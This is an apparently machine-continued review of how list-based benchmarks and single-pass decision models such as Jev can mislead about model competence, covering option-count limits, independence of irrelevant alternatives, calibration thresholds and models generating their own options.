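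Sometimes a technical limit causes the entire drop in score. In *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, Rafe and Das (2026) gave models 600 requests made to a virtual assistant and had them choose what the user wanted from 5 to 150 options. The score for the English version of Laya fell from 85.2% with 20 options to 2.0% with 50. With 50 options, the model's 192-token limit left room only for the option names.

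The way a model gives its answer can matter just as much. With 50 options, Qwen3.6-27B scored 41.5% when it had to write out a probability for every option. The same model scored 95.2% when Rafe and Das instead read off the probability it gave to each option's label. The requests and options were also the same, so the lower score can't measure how well the model could tell the options apart.

The strongest models' scores fell only a little on this test. When the number of options rose from 5 to 150, the score fell from 99.0% to 91.3% for the decision model Jev and from 99.5% to 94.2% for Google's Gemma-4-31B.

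### Comparing in stages or in several orders

If a model's score on a long list showed the limit of its ability, presenting the same options differently shouldn't raise the score much. Lin and colleagues tried two other ways of presenting the options to Llama 3.1 8B. In the first, the model picked a winner from each of several small groups, and the winners went into further rounds until one remained. In the second, it chose from the full list several times, with the options randomly reordered each time, and then chose among its picks.

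On HotpotQA with 160 options, a single choice from the full list was right 57.5% of the time. Choosing in stages raised this to 71.0%, and reordering raised it to 76.5%. The paper describes both gains as roughly 20 points, but they are 13.5 and 19.0. Both methods take more computation, with reordering needing about six model calls per question and choosing in stages needing 42.

The exact gain from reordering is uncertain, because the same paper reports that five repetitions with different random orders averaged only 54.4%, below the score for a single choice. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Khan and colleagues found much smaller gains when they averaged Laya's probabilities over several orders on lists of 12 to 24 options. The largest gain was 2.2 points, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

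Staging can also lower accuracy. Rafe and Das had models first choose the general subject of a request and then choose among the options for that subject. Jev's accuracy dropped from 91.3% to 67.3%, mainly because it picked the right subject only 70.3% of the time. When the first stage uses a different and harder question, the model can eliminate the key before comparing it with any other option. In the method used by Lin and colleagues, the model answers the original question at every stage, but it still can't recover the key after choosing another option from the key's group.

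The gain from staging is still good evidence against treating a score on a long list as a model's true competence. Llama had the same knowledge and the same 160 passages in both cases, but scored 13.5 points higher when it compared fewer at a time. Its 57.5% is a fair estimate of how it would perform in a system that shows it all 160 at once, but underestimates how well it can tell the right passage from the wrong ones. Conversely, a four-option score can overestimate how well a model would search a long list.

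## Is a selection test fair when the model's job is to select?

Selection benchmarks mislead mainly when people use them to predict what a model would do without a list. But some software always gives the model a list. A program that forwards customer emails has the model choose among the company's departments, and a program that screens comments has it answer yes or no. For these systems, a test without the list would be less realistic.

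### How a decision model works

Decision models only make choices. TypeSafe AI announced the best-known one, Jev, on 15 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), suggests using Jev for "smart if-statements", the points in a program where hand-written rules are too brittle to pick the right branch.

Jev takes a state s (the text or data to judge), a question q and a candidate set O. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) write the output as a probability p(o | s, q, O) for each option o, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Jev's answer is the option with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Jev computes all the probabilities in a single pass through its network and usually answers in under half a second. It can't work through a problem in steps, as an ordinary language model can by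 making a new pass for every token it writes.

Jev can choose from up to 255 options, rate something on an ordered scale, or answer yes or no. *What is Jev?* (2026), an explainer from Jevals, a site that tests such models, shows a real request about a support ticket from a customer whose payouts had failed three times in a week. Jev gave the billing team a probability of 0.97, ahead of technical, account and sales, and put the chance that the customer was asking for a refund at 0.07. In another request, a coding agent was about to overwrite the main copy of a shared project, and the options were to run the command, ask a person or block it. Jev gave 0.50 to asking and 0.49 to blocking, so a tiny change in the probabilities would have changed the decision.

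TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but there are many open counterparts. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (Rastogi and Saravia, 2026) compares several of them. Nimble labels the options A, B, C and so on, and reads the probability that a language model assigns to each letter as the next token. Decision 1.0 and 2.0 compare the network's internal representation of each option with its representation of the question. Cloudflare's Clef answers several questions from one prompt using a more elaborate scoring network.

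Rastogi and Saravia trained five scoring methods on the same data and the same 0.6-billion-parameter language model. The choice of method hardly mattered, as all five scored between 81.3% and 82.0%. Replacing the language model with one of 4 billion parameters added 4 points on questions from the training sources and 11 points on questions from other sources. A decision model's ability therefore seems to come mostly from the language model it is built on.

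### What the benchmarks contain

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduced JEVal, which has 11,257 items from 36 existing datasets, most of them in English and the rest in Chinese. General knowledge and reasoning is the largest of its ten domains, at 23.1%. Others include law, medicine, finance, tool use and personal preferences. About 85% of the items require choosing from a list of 2 to 255 options, with a median of five. Duan and colleagues built lists for the datasets that had none.

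Jev scored 78.4% on JEVal's choice and yes-or-no questions. The best of the 25 configurations tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna without written reasoning, scored 80.9%. Decision models did best when the input contained the evidence, as in questions about long documents. In medicine, finance and law, the best decision model scored three to six points lower than the best ordinary language model.

JevBench is much smaller. Yang and colleagues describe 231 public items in three tiers: 48 easy, 72 "original" and 111 hard. The hard items involve applying policies, working with dates or following rules with several steps. Jev scored 100% on the easy tier, 98.6% on the "original" tier and 71.2% on the hard tier.

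### The case for testing with a list

Suppose a model that sorts tickets picks billing because the other three teams clearly don't fit. On an exam, this might hide that the model couldn't have named the answer without the list. But the ticket system always lists the same four teams, so ruling out three of them is a good way to sort tickets. The software can also guarantee that one option is right if the only possible actions are to run a command, ask a person or block the command.

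This argument is strong, but it justifies a test only for the lists that the system will be given in use. A model's score on JEVal's medical questions is no better a guide to diagnosis without a list of options than its score on any other multiple-choice exam. Even for a system that only selects, choosing from five options that researchers put together for a dataset may be much easier than choosing from the list in a company's software, where many options may be similar.

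The right option may also be missing when a model is used in practice. In *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, Willison (2026) describes having Jev score 100 search results found by a cheaper program, which may have missed the right result. Jevals advises developers to add an "other" option, because the probabilities must add up to 1 even when no option fits.

That helps only if the model chooses "other" when it should. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option with "none of the above" in 2,382 medical questions. The accuracy of two versions of Jev fell from about 78% to about 66%. On questions they had answered correctly before the change, the two versions chose "none of the above" only 70–71% of the time. As in Bedi and colleagues' test, "none of the above" was always the right choice.

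A benchmark also treats each choice as separate, whereas an agent makes choices in sequence. Duan and colleagues tested sequential choices on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a shop and an airline. DeepSeek-V4-Flash normally chose each action and wrote the details. When Jev chose the actions and DeepSeek still wrote the details, the share of requests handled successfully fell from 77.6% to 66.1%. The median time per request fell from 267 seconds to 161, but the slowest requests took longer because mistakes led to repeated lookups and retries.

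A small rise in the error rate per turn could produce a drop of that size. Requests took about 13 turns on average, so if every turn carried the same extra risk, one additional fatal mistake in roughly 80 turns would explain the whole difference. That is a little over one percentage point per decision, which a developer comparing two benchmark scores might easily dismiss. Each system attempted each task only once, so the true drop could be somewhat larger or smaller.

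### Options that a model can't discard unread

To find out what a model can't decide in one pass, Yang and colleagues built a test in which every wrong option also appears in the text. In one task, the model has to find a user's access code among other users' records. Every code on the list belongs to someone in those records, so the model can't pick the right one by recognising what an access code looks like. A program computes the right answer, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement.

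Jev made no mistakes on this task, with texts of up to 20,000 tokens and lists of up to 64 codes. Other models lost many points on lists of that length in other tests. The difference is probably due to the task, since a code either belongs to the user or doesn't, and 63 clearly wrong codes make the choice no harder than three do.

Another task uses a log of users joining and leaving projects. The model must say either what happened to one user on a particular day or which projects the user belongs to at the end. Jev answered every question about a particular day correctly. It also got the final list of projects right when the log contained only one update for that user. Its accuracy on the final list began to fall at two updates, and with sixteen it was between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. Guessing would get 25%.

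Of Jev's 145 wrong answers, 134 were lists that had been correct earlier in the log. It had usually missed the later updates. Asking it to think step by step didn't help, which is unsurprising for a model that can't write anything down. Yang and colleagues then changed the log to find the cause:

| Log with sixteen updates | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Only the user's own entries | 100% |
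| User's entries together at the end, after everyone else's | 64% |
| User's entries at the end, after essay text of the same length | 99% |

So Jev can combine sixteen updates in one pass, but it fails when it also has to tell those updates apart from similar entries about other people. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, correctly answered 96% of the questions with two or more updates when it could reason in writing, and 77% when it had to answer in one pass.

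The option lists in this task may still contain a clue. Another decision model, CLM-8B, did no better than chance at finding an access code among four, yet it scored 80% on the questions with sixteen updates and 0% on those with one. Yang and colleagues suspect that it tends to choose particular options. A tendency to choose the longest list of projects would fit these scores, because the right answer after one update is a single project, and 137 of Jev's 145 wrong answers named fewer projects than the right one. Such a clue can't explain Jev's mistakes, but it could have raised other models' scores. Taking all the wrong options from the text prevents some shortcuts, but not necessarily all of them.

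A developer might try to avoid the problem by adding a summary of the user's current projects to the log. With a correct summary, Jev answered every question correctly. When the summary left out the last update, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61–100% of cases where it was on the list, even though the log contradicted it.

### Real decisions that take more than one pass

To see whether the same limit affects practical tasks, Yang and colleagues collected 1,131 items from JevBench and from datasets of medical research questions, bank customers' requests and ratings of chatbot replies. They first had Qwen3.8-27B answer each item in one pass and counted the items it got right as solvable in one pass. They set aside the ratings, on which no model did clearly better than always choosing the most common rating, and another 93 items whose labels they considered doubtful.

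Of the remaining 738 items, 646 were solvable in one pass. Jev got 97.5% of those right, but only 74% of the other 92. Its accuracy was 50% on items for which Qwen needed more than 4,000 tokens of written reasoning.

The dividing line is rough, because Qwen can get an item right by luck or miss one that another model would find easy. Nearly all of the gap between Jev and Qwen with reasoning also came from the hard tier of JevBench, where Jev scored 73% and Qwen 99%. On the other sources, they scored within about a point of each other. The finding therefore depends on about a hundred questions about policies, dates and rules, though the logs also support it.

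Jev's overall score depends heavily on the 93 doubtful items. Qwen got each of them wrong at least half the time even with reasoning, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the labels were wrong. Jev got 76 of them wrong, so leaving out all 93 raised its score from 86.0% to 94.6%. On 68 of those 76, it chose Qwen's usual answer. Either bad labels or a mistake that both models tend to make would explain this agreement.

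In a working system, Jev could pass difficult items to a stronger model. Yang and colleagues added this option to every list and told Jev to choose it when unsure. Jev chose it for only 1.6% of the items, including 3 of the 40 it would otherwise have got wrong. Du and colleagues found that letting Jev abstain on medical questions raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by at most half a point.

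Yet Jev's probabilities do help identify its wrong answers. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the real items, Jev was less confident in the wrong one 94% of the time. A program that handed over Jev's least confident answers did better than one that relied on Jev to choose the hand-off option. But for errors that came from an outdated summary, Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance.

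### Getting the facts right and the action wrong

A test's lists match real ones most closely when the test gives the model every action available at that moment. Li, Krishnan and Padman did this in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) for 19,663 situations from simulated households, text games, customer service and other agent tasks. They compared 17 fast systems, including Jev, with the reasoning model GPT-6.1. They asked for the next action and also asked separate factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

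Jev chose a right action in 76.3% of the situations. In 73% of the situations where it chose a wrong one, it had answered all the factual questions correctly. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, this share ranged from 73% to 85%.

The figure is high partly because Jev answered all the factual questions correctly in 83% of situations. If the facts had made no difference to its choices, 83% of its wrong actions would have followed correct answers. Jev chose wrongly in 21% of the situations where it had the facts right and in 38% of those where it had missed at least one. Misreading makes a bad choice more likely, but it is too rare to account for most of the bad choices.

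Li and colleagues worked out the consequences of each choice in the three simulators and found that 5–42% of a system's supposed mistakes were as good as the actions marked right.

The factual questions may also have missed something that the decision required. So Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the correct action. The model gets a record of events and a numbered list of four rules, and has to apply the first rule whose condition holds, or a default action if none does. It always has nine actions to choose from. Given a list of eight facts instead of the record, Jev chose correctly every time, although four of the facts were irrelevant to the rules. Given the record, it chose correctly 79.1% of the time, even though it answered questions about the four relevant facts almost perfectly.

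In 125 of its 251 errors, the model applied a later rule whose condition also held, and in 103 it acted on a true fact that none of the rules mentioned. In the remaining 23, it chose the default action although a rule applied. Each of these actions is plausible because it fits something true about the situation, so a model can reject it only by applying the rules in order.

Adding Jev's own answers about the facts to the record raised its accuracy to 96.8%. When a short program applied the rules to those answers instead, accuracy reached 99.6%. This supports TypeSafe AI's advice, in the *Introduction* to its documentation, to split a complicated judgement into narrow questions and combine the answers in code.

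It works less well when nobody has written down the rules. On a sample of the original situations, even giving Jev the correct answers to the factual questions raised its accuracy by only 4 points. A model given a complete list of actions must still work out what it is trying to achieve. In the simulated household, telling Jev the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised its accuracy by 16 points. When Jev had to choose the sub-goal itself, it was right only 67% of the time.

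Choosing the right action doesn't show that the model understood the situation. On 300 coding tasks, Jev chose the right next step every time but got only 85.2% of the related factual questions right. If a developer only needs the model to choose the next step, and future tasks resemble these, the perfect score is still the relevant one.

### Luce's rule and the two buses

Anyone writing a program that uses Jev's probabilities, and not just its top choice, needs to know what those probabilities mean. The notation p(o | s, q, O) includes the whole candidate set O, so an option's probability can depend on what else is on the list. Some dependence is unavoidable because the probabilities must sum to 1. A stricter requirement is that adding options doesn't change the odds between the existing ones.

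Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, take this requirement from a rule that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 for human choices. Each option i has a fixed strength v, and its probability is its share of the total strength on the list S:

P(i | S) = v_i / Σ v_j, summing over every option j in S.

The ratio P(A)/P(B) is then v_A/v_B, whatever else the list contains. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a model that violates it shows option-set dependence.

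A well-known example shows why the rule can be wrong. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Under Luce's rule all three options have equal strength, so the commuter now drives only a third of the time:

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
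| After, if colour doesn't matter | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The last row is much more plausible, but it breaks the rule because the odds of the car against the red bus have gone from 1:1 to 2:1. Option-set dependence can therefore be sensible when two options are effectively the same.

Researchers usually measure such changes with the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P(A)/P(B)), in units called nats. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by e, about 2.72. In the last row of the table, the odds doubled, a shift of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

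### Adding one option to Jev's list

Rajput and colleagues tested whether Jev follows the rule. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls to Jev. Jev had to sort requests to banks and virtual assistants by what the customer wanted, and news stories by topic. For each text, they took the right label, A, and the wrong label that Jev was most likely to choose, B. They asked Jev to choose between A and B, then added a third label and asked again. They measured the shifts on the 647 of 2,500 texts for which Jev gave both A and B at least 0.05.

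Jev can return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so this noise was measured with repeated calls and subtracted. On the customer requests, adding one label still moved the odds between A and B by 0.20–0.52 nats on a root-mean-square average, which gives large shifts more weight. Unrelated labels moved the odds by 0.20–0.23 nats, although they received at most 0.1% of the probability. Labels similar to A or B moved them by 0.24–0.32 nats, and a paraphrase of B moved them by 0.43–0.52 nats.

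A shift of 0.3 nats changes a probability of 0.70 to about 0.63 or 0.76, which rarely changes the decision. Across all the banking requests, Jev's top choice changed in 5–6% of cases when the extra label was not a paraphrase and in about 15% when it was. When Rajput and colleagues repeated a request, the top choice changed in about 1% of cases.

The paraphrase is the equivalent of the blue bus. These are Jev's average probabilities, next to what each theory predicts:

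| | Right label | Wrong label | Paraphrase of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | – |
| After, by Luce's rule | 0.49 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| After, if the two wordings share evenly | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| After, measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 |

Jev behaved much more like the sensible commuter than Luce's rule predicts. The right label lost almost no probability to the paraphrase, though Jev did not treat the two wordings equally. A decision model that follows the rule would do worse here. Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately, kept the odds between A and B almost constant, but the right label lost a lot of probability to the paraphrase. Luce's rule is therefore not a good standard for every list. The shifts caused by unrelated labels are harder to defend, because a news topic has no bearing on which of two banking requests a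 customer made.

These shifts grew with the length of the list. With unrelated labels as padding, the average shift relative to a list of two was 0.26 nats for 4 options, 0.68 for 32 and 1.02 for 255. With related labels, it reached 0.80 for 255 options. On long lists, unrelated padding also tended to move the odds towards the wrong label, and it lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%. Related labels lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. Accuracy alone would therefore be a poor measure of how much the probabilities had moved.

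The study covers one version of Jev and one kind of task, using labels without descriptions. The shifts also come from texts on which Jev was at least slightly uncertain, but those are the cases in which a program is most likely to use the probabilities.

### Asking about each option separately

Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removes almost all of the dependence. The yes-probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and Rajput and colleagues found that questions sent together have no measurable effect on one another. With this method, adding other options changed the ratio between two options' yes-probabilities by less than 0.02 nats.

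Asking Jev about each option separately and choosing the one with the highest yes-probability was right 8.7 percentage points less often than giving Jev the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3% with separate questions and 84.9% with the list. Comparing the options evidently helps Jev tell similar requests apart.

On medical questions, however, Du and colleagues found that separate questions changed the accuracy of both versions of Jev by less than 0.2 points. Separate questions also made it easier to pick out reliable answers. When the researchers kept only the 5% of answers with the highest probability, answers from separate questions were right more than 99% of the time, compared with about 95% for ordinary choices. When they kept 25%, the difference was at most about two points. For D3-27B, an open decision model, separate questions made reliable answers harder to pick out.

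The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. Telling apart dozens of short labels for bank requests may depend more on comparison than judging whether a diagnosis fits a case does. Du and colleagues also divided each yes-probability by the total for the list. This keeps the odds between two options constant but makes each figure depend on the list again. If two options have yes-probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first stays at 0.9 after the division. Adding another option at 0.9 lowers the first to 0.47. A developer who wants figures that don't depend on the list has to use the undivided yes-probabilities.

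### Thresholds and comparisons across lists

Many programs act automatically only when the model's confidence is above a threshold. Suppose a company lets Jev forward a ticket without a human check when its confidence is at least 0.90, and then adds a department. If this shifts the log-odds by 0.3 nats, a ticket at 0.90 moves to about 0.87 or 0.92, so adding a department unrelated to the ticket could change whether a person checks it. A shift of 1 nat, which Rajput and colleagues found with very long lists, would move the ticket to 0.77 or 0.96.

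Confidence would not be comparable across lists even if Jev followed Luce's rule perfectly. If two options have strengths of 9 and 1, the stronger gets 0.90. Adding a third option with a strength of 5 lowers that to 0.60, although the odds between the original two are still 9:1. Rajput and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities only within one list and resetting the threshold whenever the list changes. They also advise removing near-duplicates from the list and never padding it with unrelated options.

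The threshold should come from the system's own cases as well as its own list. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, warns against defaulting to 0.50 without checking that it suits the task. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, explains why a vendor can't set the threshold in advance. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.70, about 70% of them are right. Two companies may define spam identically but receive very different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same email, so it can be calibrated for one and poorly calibrated for the other. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and converting them to probabilities using labelled examples from the company's own data.

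A developer could instead tell Jev in the input how common each kind of case is, but Jev may not use this information well. Duan and colleagues told Jev how many cases had each of four labels and asked which label an unknown case had. Jev picked the most common label in all 100 items. On average, that label accounted for 35.6% of the cases, but Jev gave it a probability of 89.4%.

Yet on JEVal, Jev's confidence differed from its accuracy by only about 5 percentage points on average, less than for any of the ordinary language models. Most JEVal questions have a definite answer, so high confidence is justified whenever the model can reliably produce it. In the label test, the true answer was uncertain by design. A program that only needs the most likely label could rely on Jev there, but one that multiplied Jev's probabilities by the severity of each mistake would get badly wrong results.

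## Can models decide well when they must produce the options themselves?

Giving a model a list of options removes several steps of a decision. Before she can choose, a surgeon whose patient has low calcium after thyroid surgery has to notice that the result calls for a decision, gather information, think of possible causes and treatments, and recognise if none of them will do. The MMLU question about this patient leaves the model only the choice. It provides the relevant findings and the names of four vessels, and its format implies that there is something to explain and that one option is right.

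Doctors go back and forth between these steps, but a model can fail at one and manage the others.

### Noticing

*OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that work as long-term personal assistants, measures whether a system acts on a problem it has noticed. It compares OpenAI's Astra with DeepSeek on 275 cases in which both had correctly judged the situation in time. Astra took suitable action in 268 cases and succeeded in 262. DeepSeek took suitable action in 227 and succeeded in 207. In 48 of its 68 failures, DeepSeek never took suitable action.

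In one case, both systems noticed that two records disagreed. Astra asked for permission to request a correction and sent the request the next day, leaving the record holder to establish the facts. DeepSeek only kept the conflict on its list of things to monitor. If a test had listed "request a correction" as an option, DeepSeek might well have chosen it.

The 275 cases exclude every problem that either system missed, so they don't show how often models fail to notice a problem. Astra also ran in OpenAI's own agent software, which may account for some of the difference.

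A model also has to notice when the facts don't settle a question. Suppose someone ranks sushi first, burgers second, jambalaya third and tiramisu fourth. Nobody can tell from this ranking whether they would rather have sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya, because the first pair contains both the best dish and the worst. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked 60 such questions. GPT-5.2 never pointed out that the answer was unknown, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b did so about once. Both models answered correctly every time one pair was clearly better.

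Listing "not enough information" as an option can do this noticing for the model. In another test, Hosseini and colleagues gave models 150 statements about which of two items someone preferred, covering 100 items in all. They then asked about two items that the statements might or might not connect. These are the scores of two models with and without a list of options:

| Model | Options | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions |
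|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 100% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Listed | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | None | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Listed | 33% | 100% |

The reminder that a question might have no answer was enough for Gemini. Claude started flagging information as missing even when it wasn't. Each percentage is based on only about 30 questions, so it is approximate, but the changes are too large to be chance.

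### Gathering information

An exam question usually includes the facts that matter and few others. *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (Johri, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the case of a man in intensive care with a sudden blistering rash. The case summary mentions that he had a fever and was wrapped tightly in blankets, which points to a sweat rash. A doctor at the bedside would have to notice the blankets and realise they mattered.

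The CRAFT-MD framework makes the tested model obtain such facts by talking to a patient, played by a second language model that answers in everyday language from the case summary. The tested model asks questions until it is confident, then gives a diagnosis, either freely or by choosing from four options. A third model grades the free responses by answer matching. Most of the 2,000 cases came from MedQA, the medical exam benchmark.

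The models are now old, but the design separates the effect of the options from the effect of having the facts. GPT-4 scored as follows:

| Information given to GPT-4 | Four options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Case summary | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Its own conversation with the patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The conversation, rewritten as a summary | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Only the patient's opening description | 52.0% | 13.3% |

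When a conversation replaced the summary, GPT-4's score fell about 19 points with options and 22 without. After correcting for chance, it kept about two thirds of its score with options and only 54% without them. The options appear only after the conversation, so they couldn't have helped GPT-4 decide what to ask. They could still help it make a diagnosis from incomplete information, because telling four diseases apart takes fewer facts than identifying one among hundreds.

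Johri and colleagues suspected that models had trouble combining facts scattered through a dialogue. To test this, they had each conversation rewritten as a single paragraph. GPT-4 recovered only 4 of the 19 points it had lost with options, and less than 1 of the 22 it had lost without them. Most of the loss therefore seems to have come from facts that never emerged in the conversation. Some of these facts may have been missing because the simulated patient described them too vaguely, not because GPT-4 failed to ask.

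The three other models in these comparisons also did worse in conversation. Mistral-v2-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7% when given a case summary and options, but 6.6% in conversation without options.

A model may also decide not to look for information at all. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), a model can inspect or skip safety evidence before deciding whether to go ahead with a deployment. When a model skips it, the researchers change one detail, such as making the evidence free to retrieve or the possible problem more severe, and see whether the model now inspects it. In some cases, models inspected the evidence less often when it was scattered through background material than when it looked more like a report. This difference would not show up in a test that always provides a neat report.

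Newer models also ask for information they don't need. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* with problems such as four residents choosing an apartment. Each resident ranks the four apartments. To avoid giving anyone a bad result, the group must pick the apartment whose worst ranking is better than the worst ranking of any other.

In one version, the model doesn't know whether the first resident prefers Apartment 1 or Apartment 3. Apartment 1 wins either way, so the model should choose it. In a second version, the unknown preference is between Apartments 1 and 2, and the winner depends on it, so the model should ask. In a third version, no apartment meets the limits on rent and commuting time. The model should propose the smallest permitted change, such as raising the rent limit from 7,000 to 10,000, and say which apartment this would allow.

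On 4,320 problems of this kind, half of which required no question or change, GPT-6 Astra made 321 errors. In 303 of them, it should have acted on the information it already had. The same was true of 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Both models would have scored very high on a test made up only of problems that require a question.

### Thinking of the options

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2026), Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models receive information about each case in stages and are asked for a differential diagnosis, tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. They usually got the final diagnosis right, but often failed more than 80% of the questions about differential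 diagnosis.

The failure rate is high partly because the scoring is strict. The questions are "select all that apply", and medical students matched each model's written reply to the Manual's list of options. A reply counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones, so a reply that named five of six plausible conditions failed.

Average accuracy was much higher, between 81% and 90% across all question types. In Rao and colleagues' statistical analysis, accuracy was only about 21 points lower on differential diagnosis than on final diagnosis. These figures fit the failure rates only if accuracy includes partial credit. For example, a model that judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, with independent errors, would have an accuracy of 85% but a failure rate of 80%, because it would get the whole set right only 20% of the time.

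The study also ranks models by the area of a five-sided chart with one corner for each question type. A model that scores 0.9 on every type gets an area of 0.81, so the area spreads the scores out more than an average does. The area and the average rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

The 80% figure probably doesn't measure how well models produce diagnoses. Rao and colleagues describe failures in "generating" them, but they also say that models received the questions exactly as they appear in the Manual, which suggests that the prompts included the options. If so, the models had trouble judging a list, as in *SATA-BENCH*, where even the best model usually missed the exact set. If the prompts didn't include the options, the models still had to match the list exactly, and a reasonable extra diagnosis might have counted against them.

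The final diagnosis is also easier for reasons unrelated to the models' abilities. It comes after the test results, and a question with one right answer gives a model fewer ways to fail than one with six right answers. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but a failure rate doesn't show whether a model listed too few conditions or too many. They also switched off optional reasoning settings and didn't test any doctors for comparison.

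A clearer way to test how well a model thinks of options is to have it write the list and have another model choose from it. *Learning to Formalize* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a simulated robot arm that had to carry out instructions such as stacking blocks or closing a drawer. The decision model Jev completed 22 of 200 tasks when it chose from up to 34 generic motions, and 93 when it chose from three target positions that DeepSeek V4 Flash proposed to suit the situation.

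Jev was the same in both cases, so the list made the difference. The second list was also much shorter, which could have helped by itself.

A larger experiment used 1,011 tasks and JEV-27B, an open decision model from AutoTrust AI Lab. Pei and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to write lists of three positions, using about 36,000 lists written by DeepSeek as examples. They compared these with the same models before training, with a fixed list, and with a larger model that produced its own actions:

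| Source of the options | Model that chose | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained | JEV-27B | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | JEV-27B | 52.1% |
| Fixed list of up to 34 motions | JEV-27B | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | JEV-27B | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | JEV-27B | 4.5% |
| No list | Qwen3.5-27B produced each action itself | 31.8% |

With the same model choosing, the share of completed tasks ranged from 4.5% to 52.6%, depending on which model wrote the options. Some of this difference came from formatting rather than the quality of the options. The untrained 1.7B model ended 945 attempts by writing lists that the program couldn't use, while the untrained 4B model did so 379 times. Without training, the 4B model completed only 19% of its other attempts, compared with 53% for the trained version, so training must have improved more than the format.

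As Pei and colleagues point out, the model that chooses can't pick an option that was never proposed. The same limit applies when a search program supplies the options and misses the right one, but here a model has to invent them. Neither trained version completed any of the 29 drawer-closing tasks, although the untrained 4B model completed 14. The trained models may never have proposed a suitable movement, or JEV-27B may have rejected one.

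The experiment doesn't show how much JEV-27B contributed, because Pei and colleagues didn't compare its choices with random picks from the same three positions. If the list-writer usually proposed three good positions, the choice among them would hardly have mattered.

### Seeing that nothing will work

Sometimes no valid option exists. Hosseini and colleagues studied this with matching problems, such as assigning doctors to hospitals when each side ranks the other. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. A stable matching always exists, but if the rankings contain ties, a stricter version may be impossible. For example, a matching is "super stable" only if no doctor and hospital would both be at least as happy with each other as with the partners they got.

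Models either constructed a matching or chose one from a short list. When constructing a matching, they could reply that none existed. With ten participants on each side, GPT-5.2 found a super stable matching in 87% of the solvable problems and recognised 65% of the impossible ones. With thirty on each side, it solved none of the solvable problems and returned no valid matching in 93% of them. Its score on the impossible problems rose to 97% because it had mostly stopped solving problems, which counted as correct when no solution existed.

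When choosing from a list, the models made the opposite mistake. These figures cover several kinds of strict matching, with "none of the above" as one of the options:

| Model | Chose "none" when a listed matching was right | Chose "none" when no solution existed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0% | 3% |

So the models gave up too often when they had to construct a matching, and too rarely when they could choose one. Someone who saw only the selection results would conclude that these models never give up on a solvable problem.

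When the models chose wrongly, they nearly always picked a matching that met a weaker version of the requirement. When asked for a super stable matching, for example, they tended to pick one that met the next strictest standard. These nearly right options are a source of error that a model doesn't face when it constructs its own answer.

Correctly choosing "none" is also easier than recognising that a problem has no solution, so a perfect score on the first would not show that a model could do the second. A model can reject five listed matchings by finding one fault in each. To know that no matching works, it has to rule out every possible one, and with thirty participants on each side there are far too many to check individually. Efficient methods exist, but Hosseini and colleagues found that the models mostly relied on trial and error.

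Giving up also prevented the models from improving. In a follow-up, GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b were told what was wrong with their answer and could try again up to twice. This helped a lot on problems about exchanging houses, where they usually proposed a solution, but hardly at all on matching problems, because there they often began by declaring that no solution existed and so had no proposal to correct.

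### Producing and choosing on the same problems

Li and colleagues gave models 1,080 of their apartment-style problems in two forms. In one, the model wrote its decision and the details, such as which apartment to take or what to ask. In the other, it chose from four complete replies, exactly one of which was right. In two of the replies, the model would take an action, and in the other two it would ask a question or propose a change.

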